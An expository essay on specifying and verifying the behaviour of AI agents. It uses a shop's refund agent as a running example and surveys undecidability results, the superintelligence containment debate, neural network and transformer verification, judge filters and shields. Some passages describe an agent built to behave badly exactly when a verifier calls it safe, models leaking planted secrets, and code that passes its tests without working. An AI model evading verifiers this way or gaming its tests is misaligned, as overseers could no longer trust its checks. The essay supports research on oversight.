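The golden rule shows how quickly the knowledge required can grow. An agent that considers only its own preferences needs one comparison for each action and preference. This can go badly wrong, since a judge who doesn't want to go to prison would never send anyone there. If the agent considers everyone's preferences instead, then two actions, five preferences each and 8 billion people require 80 billion comparisons. A computer could make them in 80 seconds at a billion a second, but nobody has a record of all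 40 billion preferences to give it. A shop is much more likely to know in advance what it needs.

### A refund policy in four rules

Suppose the shop writes this policy:

1. Approve the claim if the customer has proof of purchase and the returned goods are faulty.
2. Approve the claim if the customer has proof of purchase and returns the goods unused within 30 days.
3. Approve the claim if tracking shows no delivery, unless two or more other parcels have gone missing at the same address in the past year.
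4. Deny every other claim.

The rules cover every possible claim and never contradict each other. A programmer could write an agent that follows them perfectly, and it would still make decisions the shop regrets.

A widow tries to return an exercise bike that her husband bought two weeks before he died. It is still in its box and she has the receipt, but 41 days have passed, so the agent denies the claim under rule 4. The manager would have approved it at once, but the rules don't take a death into account.

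A man buys a working lamp, finds a broken one of the same model in a skip, and returns the broken one with his new receipt. He has proof of purchase and the returned lamp is faulty, so the agent approves the claim under rule 1. The claim satisfies the rule's wording but not its purpose, much as a coding agent's program can pass its tests without working. The shop can start checking serial numbers, but the next fraudster may swap a part inside the lamp.

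Rule 3 treats people in flats unfairly. Suppose couriers lose 1% of parcels at random and every household gets five parcels a year. A house loses 0.05 parcels a year on average, and only about one house in 1,000 loses two or more. A block of 100 flats with one street address loses five a year on average, and has a 96% chance of losing two or more. For much of the year, almost no one in the block could claim for a missing parcel. If most of the town's poorer residents or immigrants live in flats, the rule discriminates against them without mentioning them. Even finding this out requires deciding which groups to compare. Großmann notes that conclusions about bias depend on choices like this, including which characteristics to protect and how to measure unfairness.

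### Side effects, conflicts and the word "reasonable"

Some failures come from side effects that the rules don't mention. Suppose a customer returns a heater that caught fire. The agent correctly refunds her and closes the claim, but 500 other customers still have the same heater. A clerk would have warned the manager. Limiting the agent to three actions greatly reduces the harm it can do directly, but it doesn't prevent harm that the agent could have reported.

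Other failures come from conflicts between rules. After the widow complains, the shop might add a rule to approve unused returns from bereaved customers for 90 days, and later another that forbids refunds without proof of purchase. If a customer covered by the first rule has no proof of purchase, the agent can't obey both. A program can find the conflict, but someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

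Even in a narrow job, how hard it is to write down what is wanted depends on the values involved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people will accept a trade-off between a shop's costs and its customers' convenience. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system, which has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Its domain is fairly well defined, with posts as inputs and a few permitted actions, but the disputes over its decisions are among the most general that people have.

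A single word can also make a rule depend on general judgement. A shop might promise to refund goods that fail "within a reasonable time". To apply this to a £40 kettle, the agent has to know how long kettles last, what people expect at that price and how often this customer boils water. The shop could instead write "within two years", which is easy to check but too long for socks and too short for a fridge. Stenseke says lawmakers often leave laws vague on purpose so that courts can keep interpreting them as new situations arise. Words such as "fair" and "generous" cause similar trouble because people use them to describe behaviour and judge it at the same time.

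Today's language models can apply such words to a complaint about a kettle, so a shop can include those words in its instructions. But the decision then depends on a general model's judgement, and the shop loses the kind of guarantee it had for the four rules.

### When a specification stops changing

Spizzirri argues that better rules alone won't solve the problem in the long run. The argument combines three difficulties:

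- Facts about how people behave don't settle how anyone ought to behave.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no way of weighting them is the correct one.
- AI systems in wide use change the world, so the values that people gave them no longer fit it.

Each difficulty has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri thinks the remedies undermine each other. For example, developers can avoid weighting values by giving a system several separate objectives. But somebody still has to choose those objectives, and facts about behaviour can't settle the choice. The meaning of the objectives may also change as people use the system.

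Spizzirri illustrates the change in meaning with an assistant that must get its users' consent before doing anything important. Users come to trust it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still has their explicit approval, but they may no longer be deciding freely. The people who wrote the requirement didn't distinguish these two senses of consent. Refund policies can go out of date in a similar way. A photograph of a receipt was decent proof of purchase until anyone could generate a convincing fake, and an agent that accepts photographs gives people a reason to fake them.

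Spizzirri criticizes closing a specification, so that it no longer changes in response to what it governs, rather than specifications in general. A shop can keep its refund policy open by reviewing it every Monday. This fits Spizzirri's view that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under outside monitoring. For refunds, monitoring seems to matter more than limiting the tool to one domain, because fake receipts turn up within that domain.

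The argument isn't a proof, and Spizzirri accepts that some closed specification might overcome all three difficulties. Keeping a specification open also has risks. If the shop relaxes a rule whenever enough customers complain, fraudsters will complain to get it relaxed. Großmann describes a subtler risk, in which AI systems gradually change the preferences people later use to judge them.

### Passing 2% of cases to a person

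The shop doesn't have to write a rule for everything, because its agent can pass unclear cases to a person. Spizzirri objects that leaving each decision to people doesn't scale, but the shop needs people only for the unclear cases.

Suppose 2% of the shop's 1,000 daily claims are unclear and each takes a person 15 minutes. Those 20 cases take five hours of work a day. At £20 an hour, that costs £100, or 10p for every claim the shop receives. If people handled all 1,000 claims at three minutes each, the work would take 50 hours and cost £1,000. A million such shops would pass on 20 million cases a day and need 625,000 people working eight hours each, but the cost per claim would still be 10p.

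Having to ask for help would be a bigger problem in a job with more frequent decisions. A robot nursing home attendant that acted every ten seconds and found 2% of its situations unclear would call for help about every eight minutes. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that an agent that constantly needs instruction or approval is worse than useless. He concludes that even a robot waiter or nursing home attendant would need autonomy, creativity and the other abilities of a general intelligence.

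Passing cases on also assumes the agent can tell which ones are unclear. Suppose it recognises 90% of the unclear claims and mistakes 1% of the clear ones for unclear. It passes on about 28 claims a day, which takes seven hours, and still decides two unclear ones a day by itself, or 730 a year.

These may include the most serious mistakes. The widow's claim might reach a person if she mentions her husband's death and the agent sees why it matters. The claim from the man with the broken lamp looks ordinary, so the agent has no reason to pass it on. Each refusal to a tenant in the block of flats also looks routine. To notice the discrimination, someone has to compare many decisions, including those the agent found easy.

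The person who receives a case needs enough time and information to judge it, and permission to depart from the rules. Otherwise she will deny the widow's claim under rule 4, just as the agent did. The case also has to be able to wait. A refund can usually wait until tomorrow, but a warning about a dangerous heater can't, and neither can most decisions in a moving car. A fraudster could also overload the system on purpose by sending 500 strange claims in one day, which would take 125 hours to review and delay real customers' cases.

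The shop can pass on fewer cases by writing rules for the kinds that recur. If five of the 20 unclear claims each day concern goods that the shop sent to the wrong address, it can write a rule for these and pass on only 15. The same kinds of problem probably recur in a shop that has sold the same goods for years, but an assistant that answers questions about anything will keep meeting new ones.

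## Checking whether a given system behaves as specified

Suppose the shop has settled on its refund policy and a supplier delivers a refund agent. An inspector must check whether the agent follows the policy in every case. How hard this is depends on what the inspector knows about the agent. No method works every time if the agent could be any program, but if it is a table with 1,048,576 entries, a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second can check it in about a millisecond.

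### Programs that could be anything

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. It applies whenever some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover a property of the code itself, such as being at most 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

The proof shows that a perfect verifier would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a verifier could read any agent's code and always tell correctly whether the agent never approves a refund that the policy forbids. Now suppose we want to know whether an arbitrary program A halts on an input w.

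1. Write a new refund agent that begins every claim by running A on w.
2. If that run ends, have the agent approve the claim, whatever it is.
3. Give the agent's code to the verifier, without running it.

If A halts on w, the agent approves everything, including forbidden refunds. If A never halts, the agent never reaches the second step and approves nothing. The verifier's answer would therefore settle whether A halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every A and w, so the verifier can't exist. The same construction works for other properties, with a suitable action in place of "approve the claim".

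*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct way to defeat a verifier. An agent contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the agent's own code. If the result is "safe", the agent pays a forbidden refund. If the result is "unsafe", it follows the policy perfectly.

A supplier has no reason to build either of these odd agents. The theorem still allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", for instance whenever the code contains a loop with no fixed limit.

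### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than people. It supposes there is a perfect test for whether a program, given the state of the world as input, would harm humans. It then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and harms humans if the calculation ends. A perfect test for harm would again solve the halting problem.

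They connect this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can run any program on any input. They also define containment strictly, as a control that stops the machine whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. The result depends on the requirement to let the machine act when it would do no harm. A control that blocked everything it couldn't prove harmless would still protect people, but it would also block some harmless actions.

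Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that this can't help with superintelligence. People will want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, problems that require broad inputs and an unrestricted programming language.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, even though particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem have proofs. Developers have to check only one system, and they can design it to be easier to check and not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for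 reasons, and an AI system could too.

CSER is right about what the theorem covers, and the refund agent is a clear case, since its job doesn't require it to run other people's programs. The reply is less reassuring about general systems, because developers have already chosen to let coding agents write and run new programs. CSER also accepts that a system may be too complicated to predict in practice, even where no theorem rules out predicting it.

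### Programs that always stop

Testing every possible input works for the refund agent because the agent always stops and its input has a fixed length. Melo and colleagues point out that checking any such system is decidable, since there are only 2^L possible inputs of L bits.

Testing every case quickly becomes impractical when the input includes free text. A 300-bit message holds about 37 characters, enough for "the heater you sent me does not work". There are about 2 × 10^90 such messages, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need 6 × 10^73 years. Adding the 20 facts raises the number of cases to about 2 × 10^96. Memory has a similar effect. If the agent's decision depends on the last ten claims instead of one, its input grows from 20 bits to 200, which allows about 1.6 × 10^60 cases.

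A language model produces a piece of text and stops, but an agent that calls the model in a loop until a certain output appears may never stop. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds. They also want designers to keep the number of possible states down to something like 2^80, which they call tractable, although one computer checking a billion states a second would need 38 million years to check that many.

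An auditor who can't test a system on every input may test a sample, but the sample can miss failures. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets in language models and recorded the models' answers to every prompt in small sets of 4,096. In 30 combinations of a model and a secret, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would have found no leak in about 41% of these combinations. If only one prompt leaks, a sample of this size misses it 94% of the time.

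Even in the full check, the verdict on the whole set for one of 48 combinations depended on whether the model processed the prompts in batches or one at a time. A complete check therefore covers the system only as it ran during the check, and a shop that later runs it differently may get different answers.

Feng and Stiller also prove that limiting prompt length doesn't make the general problem tractable. If each run of the model takes polynomial time, certifying that no permitted prompt causes a leak is coNP-complete. This result assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When answers vary randomly, the inspector may have to count the random outcomes that lead to a leak, which is harder still.

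### Feed-forward networks

An inspector may do better by looking inside the system. A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The usual unit, called a ReLU, adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The shop might want to check that the network's score for "approve" stays below 0 whenever the customer has no proof of purchase.

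Großmann notes that such questions are NP-complete even for simple properties, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. More precisely, the NP-complete question is whether some input breaks the property. A "yes" answer is easy to check by running the network on that input.

The problem is NP-hard because a network can imitate a formula. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then the clause "a or b or not c" has the value

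1 − max(0, c − a − b),

which is 0 if a and b are "no" and c is "yes", and 1 in every other case. One ReLU computes the maximum. The network's last unit adds up the values of all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the output ever reaches that number could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

Each ReLU is either on or off. Once the inspector fixes which ones are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and the inspector can use linear programming to look for a violation. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, the same number as for the customer's message, although many of these patterns can't occur.

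Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that avoids checking most patterns of which ReLUs are on or off, by putting off that choice for each ReLU until it matters. In 2017 they tried it on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could verify, but the solver ran out of time on some questions.

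Domain structure can reduce the number of on/off patterns. If the inputs stay within a narrow range, many ReLUs are always on or always off. If only k of them can switch, at most 2^k linear programs remain. For k = 12 that is 4,096, however many other units the network has. This makes k a structural parameter like the ones that help with satisfiability.

A quicker method uses ranges instead of patterns, starting from the range of each input and calculating a range for every unit, layer by layer. It never certifies a network that breaks the property, but it can fail to certify one that satisfies it, because the calculated ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone only show that it lies between −1 and 1.

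In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) tested this method on a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The desired property was an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method certified the property for boxes covering up to 49% of that region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

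The experiment shows only how loose the ranges are, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation that full verification is impossible. With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact method would need at most 529 small linear programs. The network also got only 95% of test grid points right, so the property may have been false somewhere.

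Researchers now compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon, which compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle. The organisers run every tool on the same kind of hardware, so the comparison is fair. However, the competition problems may not resemble the networks in real products, so the results can't show what share of those networks anyone could verify.

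### Transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should affect the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) traces the difficulty to attention, which multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. The calculation is therefore no longer made of linear pieces, and many tools lose precision by enclosing it between simpler functions. The same paper checks the effects of small numerical changes to a model's internal representation of its input. Such changes make sense for sound and images, but we may learn little from them about the effect of changing a word in a complaint.

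The theoretical difficulty depends strongly on what texts the model may receive. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether any text at all makes a given transformer output "accept". If texts can have any length and the transformer's numbers any precision, the question is undecidable. If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for every number, as real computers do, the question is decidable but can take exponential time or worse. With a limit on the length of the text, it is NP-complete. (This assumes that a limit of 1,000 tokens counts as an input of size 1,000. If it counts as a four-digit number, the problem is exponentially harder relative to its size.)

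*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified type of transformer, so it is one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

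The proof builds small transformers that check whether a text is a correct record of a counter going up to 2^(2^n). Such a transformer accepts no text shorter than 2^(2^n) tokens, which is about 4.3 billion tokens for n = 5 and 1.8 × 10^19 for n = 6. The proof therefore depends on texts far longer than any customer would write. A shop that limits complaints to 1,000 tokens faces the NP-complete version of the problem instead, which is much easier but still intractable in the worst case.

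The theorem also assumes that each position in the text attends to exactly one other position, while real models mix information from many. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct the usual kind of transformer is. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters, since such transformers might be easier to verify. They also say that, unlike feed-forward networks, transformers still mostly can't be verified in practice.

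Feng and Stiller have found one tractable type. All of its layers except the last look only at the w most recent tokens, and the last layer combines the whole text once to choose between two outputs. With D layers, each value that reaches the last one depends on at most

R = 1 + (D − 1)(w − 1)

tokens. The checking method lists the combinations of these tokens and keeps track of how they overlap. With three layers and w = 4, R is 7. If the vocabulary has ten symbols, there are 10 million combinations of seven tokens, which a computer can handle. With 50,000 symbols, as in a language model, there are 8 × 10^32. The problem becomes coNP-complete again if two layers look at the whole text. Structure can make attention easy to verify, then, but a general language model has neither the small vocabulary nor the short windows.

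### Yao on error tolerance

Three recent papers conclude from results like these that nobody can verify alignment. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof turns any formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. It requires a type of system that can implement any yes/no function of its inputs, so it doesn't apply to agents that can only follow four fixed rules.

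Yao adds that the problem stays coNP-complete if people tolerate a small error rate, as long as it is below the smallest possible nonzero rate. For the refund agent, that rate is one case in 1,048,576. Tolerating less than that means tolerating no errors, so the extension adds very little.

The number of random tests the shop needs depends on the error rate it tolerates, not on whether each claim has 20 bits or 300, so a larger tolerance greatly reduces it. With 300 bits of input, the smallest error rate above zero is about 5 × 10^−91, so a tolerance of one in a billion is far too large for the theorem to apply. This contradicts Yao's argument that critical systems are in the intractable region because they need error rates below one in a billion. About 3 billion random tests with no errors would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below that level. This testing could be quick if the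 program runs fast and another program can judge the results, but it would be infeasible if each test involves a person or an aircraft.

Random tests don't account for fraudsters or systems that search for their own edge cases, and Yao cites such systems to defend the worst-case standard. But if they are the concern, an average error rate is the wrong measure.

Yao also claims that safe networks take up no volume in the space of possible networks, so training would almost never find one. This can't be right in general. A network that denies every claim by a wide margin will still deny every claim if its weights change very slightly, so the safe networks around it take up some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) met the safety threshold, but a set with no volume should have produced none.

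### Agarwal on what testing can establish

Agarwal asks whether a verifier can be tractable and also have two other properties:

- It is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification.
- It is complete if it certifies every system that meets the specification.

Agarwal's first theorem is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once for all systems. For feed-forward networks, this follows from Katz and colleagues' result, assuming P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that the feed-forward case applies to deployed language models because their memory and precision are limited.

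The second theorem is supposed to show that a sound and tractable verifier would fail to be complete even if P and NP were the same. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tests no input in that range can't distinguish them. Since it mustn't certify the misaligned one, it has to reject both.

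However, Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. The verifier can therefore read θ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and is always right. The second theorem holds only for verifiers that judge a system by a limited number of its outputs. A customer who uses a company's model over the internet and can't see its weights faces this limit, but the company's own engineers don't have to.

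Giving up one of the three properties is often acceptable. If a sound and fast verifier rejects a good refund agent, the supplier can simplify the agent and submit it again. Agarwal accepts that sound and tractable certificates are possible for a bounded set of inputs, but thinks it is harder to be sure that the set covers the inputs the system will receive in use.

### Systems that change themselves

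Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument represents self-modification as a rule that turns the code of one version into the code of the next. The theorem makes several assumptions about the rule:

- What the next version does depends only on what the present version does, however its code is written.
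- At least one safe system becomes unsafe.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and it is still unsafe after the change.

No algorithm can then tell, for every system, whether its status will be the same after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. An example in the paper shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and its next version answers only the input 0. The next version of every safe system is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them.

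Some changes make the question undecidable. Suppose an agent denies every claim today, but tomorrow it will run an arbitrary program and, if the program halts, start approving every claim. Predicting whether it will start approving claims requires solving the halting problem. Other changes are harmless. If the policy lets the agent either approve small claims or pass them to a person, and the agent can change only which small claims it passes on, it can keep changing forever and still follow the policy. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply when designers restrict the changes to a small, fixed set.

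The shop could also test each new version on all 1,048,576 cases and install it only if it passes. If the agent changed every hour, these tests would take about nine seconds of computing time a year. This works because the domain is small, and it wouldn't work for an agent that reads free text.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects to Melo and colleagues' approach because checking one finite system doesn't answer the question for all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. A formula can describe a complete record of a program's run, and that record is finite only if the program halts. The objection matters for a system that may rebuild itself on hardware of any size, but a shop that runs a fixed agent on one server has only one finite system to check.

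### Decidable logic is not enough

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that narrow systems should be easy to certify because they work with decidable structures such as real closed fields, which follow the usual rules for adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement in the theory of these fields. The theory can't define the whole numbers, so it avoids the paradoxes of self-reference, and Gumbau Mezquita infers that tractable certification is possible.

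But a decidable problem can take an enormous amount of computation to solve. A general method for this theory that George Collins published in 1975 can take a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Ignoring constants, a statement with 20 variables could need 2^(2^20) steps, a number with 315,653 digits. The inspector who tries every combination of 20 facts has only 1,048,576 to try.

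Real arithmetic can also express yes/no choices, because the equation x · (x − 1) = 0 has only the solutions 0 and 1. Any satisfiability problem can therefore be written as a statement about real numbers, so deciding such statements is NP-hard. Verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is also intractable in the worst case, even though real arithmetic can describe every ReLU.

The refund agent is easy to check because it has few inputs and no memory, whatever logic it uses. This holds even if its supplier wrote it in an ordinary programming language, in which some questions about other programs are undecidable.

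### How much each restriction helps

A simple property sometimes makes verification easier. Suppose the inspector has a list of every state the refund system can be in and every step between them, and wants to know whether the shop could ever pay the same claim twice. A program can start from the first state and mark every state it can reach, visiting each once, in time proportional to the number of states and steps. For the most complicated specifications that Gumbau Mezquita considers, the same kind of check is PSPACE-hard. But a simple property doesn't help if the system is a neural network, because Katz and colleagues' result covers simple properties too.

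The table compares the restrictions.

| Restriction | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The program always stops and reads at most L bits | No method works for every program | At most 2^L tests: a millisecond for 20 bits, 6 × 10^73 years for 300 |
| The text has limited length (simplified transformers) | EXPSPACE-complete | In coNP |
| Only k of a network's 300 ReLUs can switch | Up to 2^300 linear programs | At most 2^k: 4,096 for k = 12 |
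| The property is simple, and someone can list all the states | PSPACE-hard in the worst case | Polynomial in the number of states |
| The system doesn't modify itself | A new check for each version, and undecidable for some kinds of change | One check |

Limiting the input and ensuring that the program stops make an otherwise impossible check possible, but rarely practical on their own. Keeping the system small, with few inputs or few units that can switch state, helps far more. Forbidding self-modification avoids repeat checks, which saves little time when a full check takes a millisecond but a great deal when it takes months.

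These results support premise 1, since the undecidability proofs all need unbounded programs, texts or changes. They give less support to premise 2, because the coNP-complete problems remain even when all inputs are finite, and the proofs don't show whether real refund agents are among the hard instances. If the shop adds a language model to read complaints, the system no longer has few inputs or a small network. An inspector who receives the finished system can still limit the length of complaints and the number of rounds the agent may run, but only the designers can make the system small or keep the language model out of decisions that need a proof.

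## Building systems so that their behaviour can be guaranteed

A supplier can choose which agent to build, whereas an inspector has to judge whatever agent arrives. The supplier needs only one agent that does the job and has a proof of safety, and it can discard all the others, including many that would have been safe.

It is easy to prove an agent safe if it doesn't have to be useful. An agent that passes every claim to a person never breaks the refund policy, and the proof takes one line, but the agent would be useless to the shop. The supplier needs a useful design that it can also prove safe.

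### Proved parts and a judge

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building systems from a few basic parts and a few operations for combining them. Designers prove that each part has the desired property and that each operation preserves it, so every system they build this way has the property, however large it is. For example, one layer of a feed-forward network always finishes after a fixed amount of calculation, so a stack of 100 layers does as well.

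Suppose the shop has two small agents, A and B, that never approve a claim without proof of purchase. An agent that uses A for electrical goods and B for everything else also has this property, as does an agent that approves a claim whenever A or B would. But combining agents in these ways may not preserve other properties. If A and B each approve at most 10 claims a day, an agent that approves whatever either of them would may approve 20.

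Nobody knows how to build a language model from parts that are proved to treat customers properly. For such models, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. Let M be the model, and let J be a judge function, with J(i, o) = 1 if o is an acceptable output for the input i and 0 if it isn't. The designers also choose a fallback output for each input, one that J accepts. The finished system returns

M(i) if J(i, M(i)) = 1, and the fallback otherwise.

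Whatever M does, J accepts the system's output. In the shop, J could compare each decision with the records in the till, and the fallback could be to pass the claim to a person. This proof doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so it covers all 2 × 10^90 possible short messages, which were too many to test.

The proof is short because the hard part is now inside the judge, J. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. In one of their examples, a model gives its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and the designers force the number to lie between 0 and 1. The system will then always return a valid number, but it may still mistake a dog for a cat. Similarly, J can guarantee that every approved claim has a receipt on file, because a program can check that. To guarantee that the agent treats customers decently, J would need a definition of decency,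 which the shop was already unable to write down.

Developers can instead train a model to act as the judge. Melo and colleagues compare J to the classifiers that some companies use to block harmful outputs. A trained judge can handle matters that nobody has defined, but it makes mistakes, so the proof shows only that the model accepted the output.

### Models in a loop

The filter also needs M to finish, since J can't judge an output that M never produces. This is a problem for agents that call a model in a loop with no fixed limit. Developers sometimes lengthen a model's reasoning by suppressing its stop signal and adding the word "Wait".

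Even if the loop ends, J may have judged only the separate steps. Suppose J accepts any goodwill payment of up to £50. An agent in a loop could make 40 payments of £50 to one customer, giving away £2,000, and J would accept each one. To prevent this, the designers have to give J access to the earlier payments and have it add them up.

Besides a counter that ends the loop, Melo and colleagues suggest giving the agent the utility function

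U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. If the largest reward is 100 and the cost after t minutes is e^(0.1t), nothing the agent could achieve is worth more than 46 minutes of work. However, this works only if the agent really maximises U, and developers can't yet guarantee that about a trained model. A counter outside the model works whatever the model's goals are.

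As Melo and colleagues point out, forcing an agent to halt doesn't make it aligned.

### Shields

An action can be harmless in itself and still make later harm unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while nothing has gone wrong yet. With this example, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain why they work out in advance which situations are already lost. They call the resulting program a shield. It needs a specification and a simplified model of the environment, and a computer builds it as follows:

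1. List the states in the model and mark those that break the specification as lost.
2. Mark any other state as lost if every action the agent could take there might lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. While the agent runs, allow only actions that can't lead to a lost state.

Suppose a shop's agent decides each morning whether one or two clerks will work on disputed refunds. Each clerk settles one dispute a day. Up to two new disputes arrive during the day, or up to three if at least five were waiting that morning, because impatient customers also complain to their banks. The shop must never have more than six disputes waiting. The model has eight states, from 0 to "7 or more".

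| Waiting this morning | Most that could be waiting tomorrow with one clerk | Most that could be waiting tomorrow with two clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 |

Having seven or more disputes waiting breaks the rule. Six is marked as lost, because even two clerks might leave seven waiting the next morning. An alarm set to go off at six would therefore be too late to guarantee that the rule is kept. Five is lost too, because even two clerks might leave six. Four isn't lost, since two clerks can keep the number from rising, and the marking stops there. The shield therefore requires two clerks when four disputes are waiting and otherwise leaves the choice to the agent.

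Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the specification as long as the model is correct, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, events could then force the agent to break the specification. The agent in the shop can still learn when one clerk is enough and save the other's wages.

Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once the inflow valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, letting in up to two litres a second. The model and the specification combine into 602 states, and a computer built the shield in less than a second. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

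The shield doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it avoids the difficulty of verifying neural networks. In one experiment, a network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of the simulation, but with one it never crashed, and it learned faster. In another, a network learned to play a submarine game from screen images, while a shield made sure the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out.

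However, the second shield had the advantage of reading the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's simulator instead of working them out from the images. A shield in the real world needs sensors or records to supply such facts. If another neural network supplies them, the guarantee doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

The number of states can also become unmanageable. Ten queues like the shop's that share clerks have 8^10 joint states, or about a billion. If each queue has its own clerks, ten shields with eight states each are enough. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work that developed shields for several agents at once and for agents that see only part of their environment.

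### Guaranteed safe AI

Shielding is a simple case of a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

If the world model is uncertain, the guarantee is a number, such as an upper limit on how much the system's actions could raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

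An untrusted AI can help find the proof, because a proof is often much easier to check than to find. For the disputes, the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} serves as a proof. Anyone can check that from each of these states, some choice of clerks is certain to keep the shop inside the set. If an AI proposed {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} instead, the check would fail at state 5.

The British research funding agency ARIA has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI to make this work. At first ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It planned to demonstrate the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

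The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, explained why he had stopped the machine learning part, which was to receive £18 million. General AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped its second round of funding for physical applications. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree soon on using gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, first for cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

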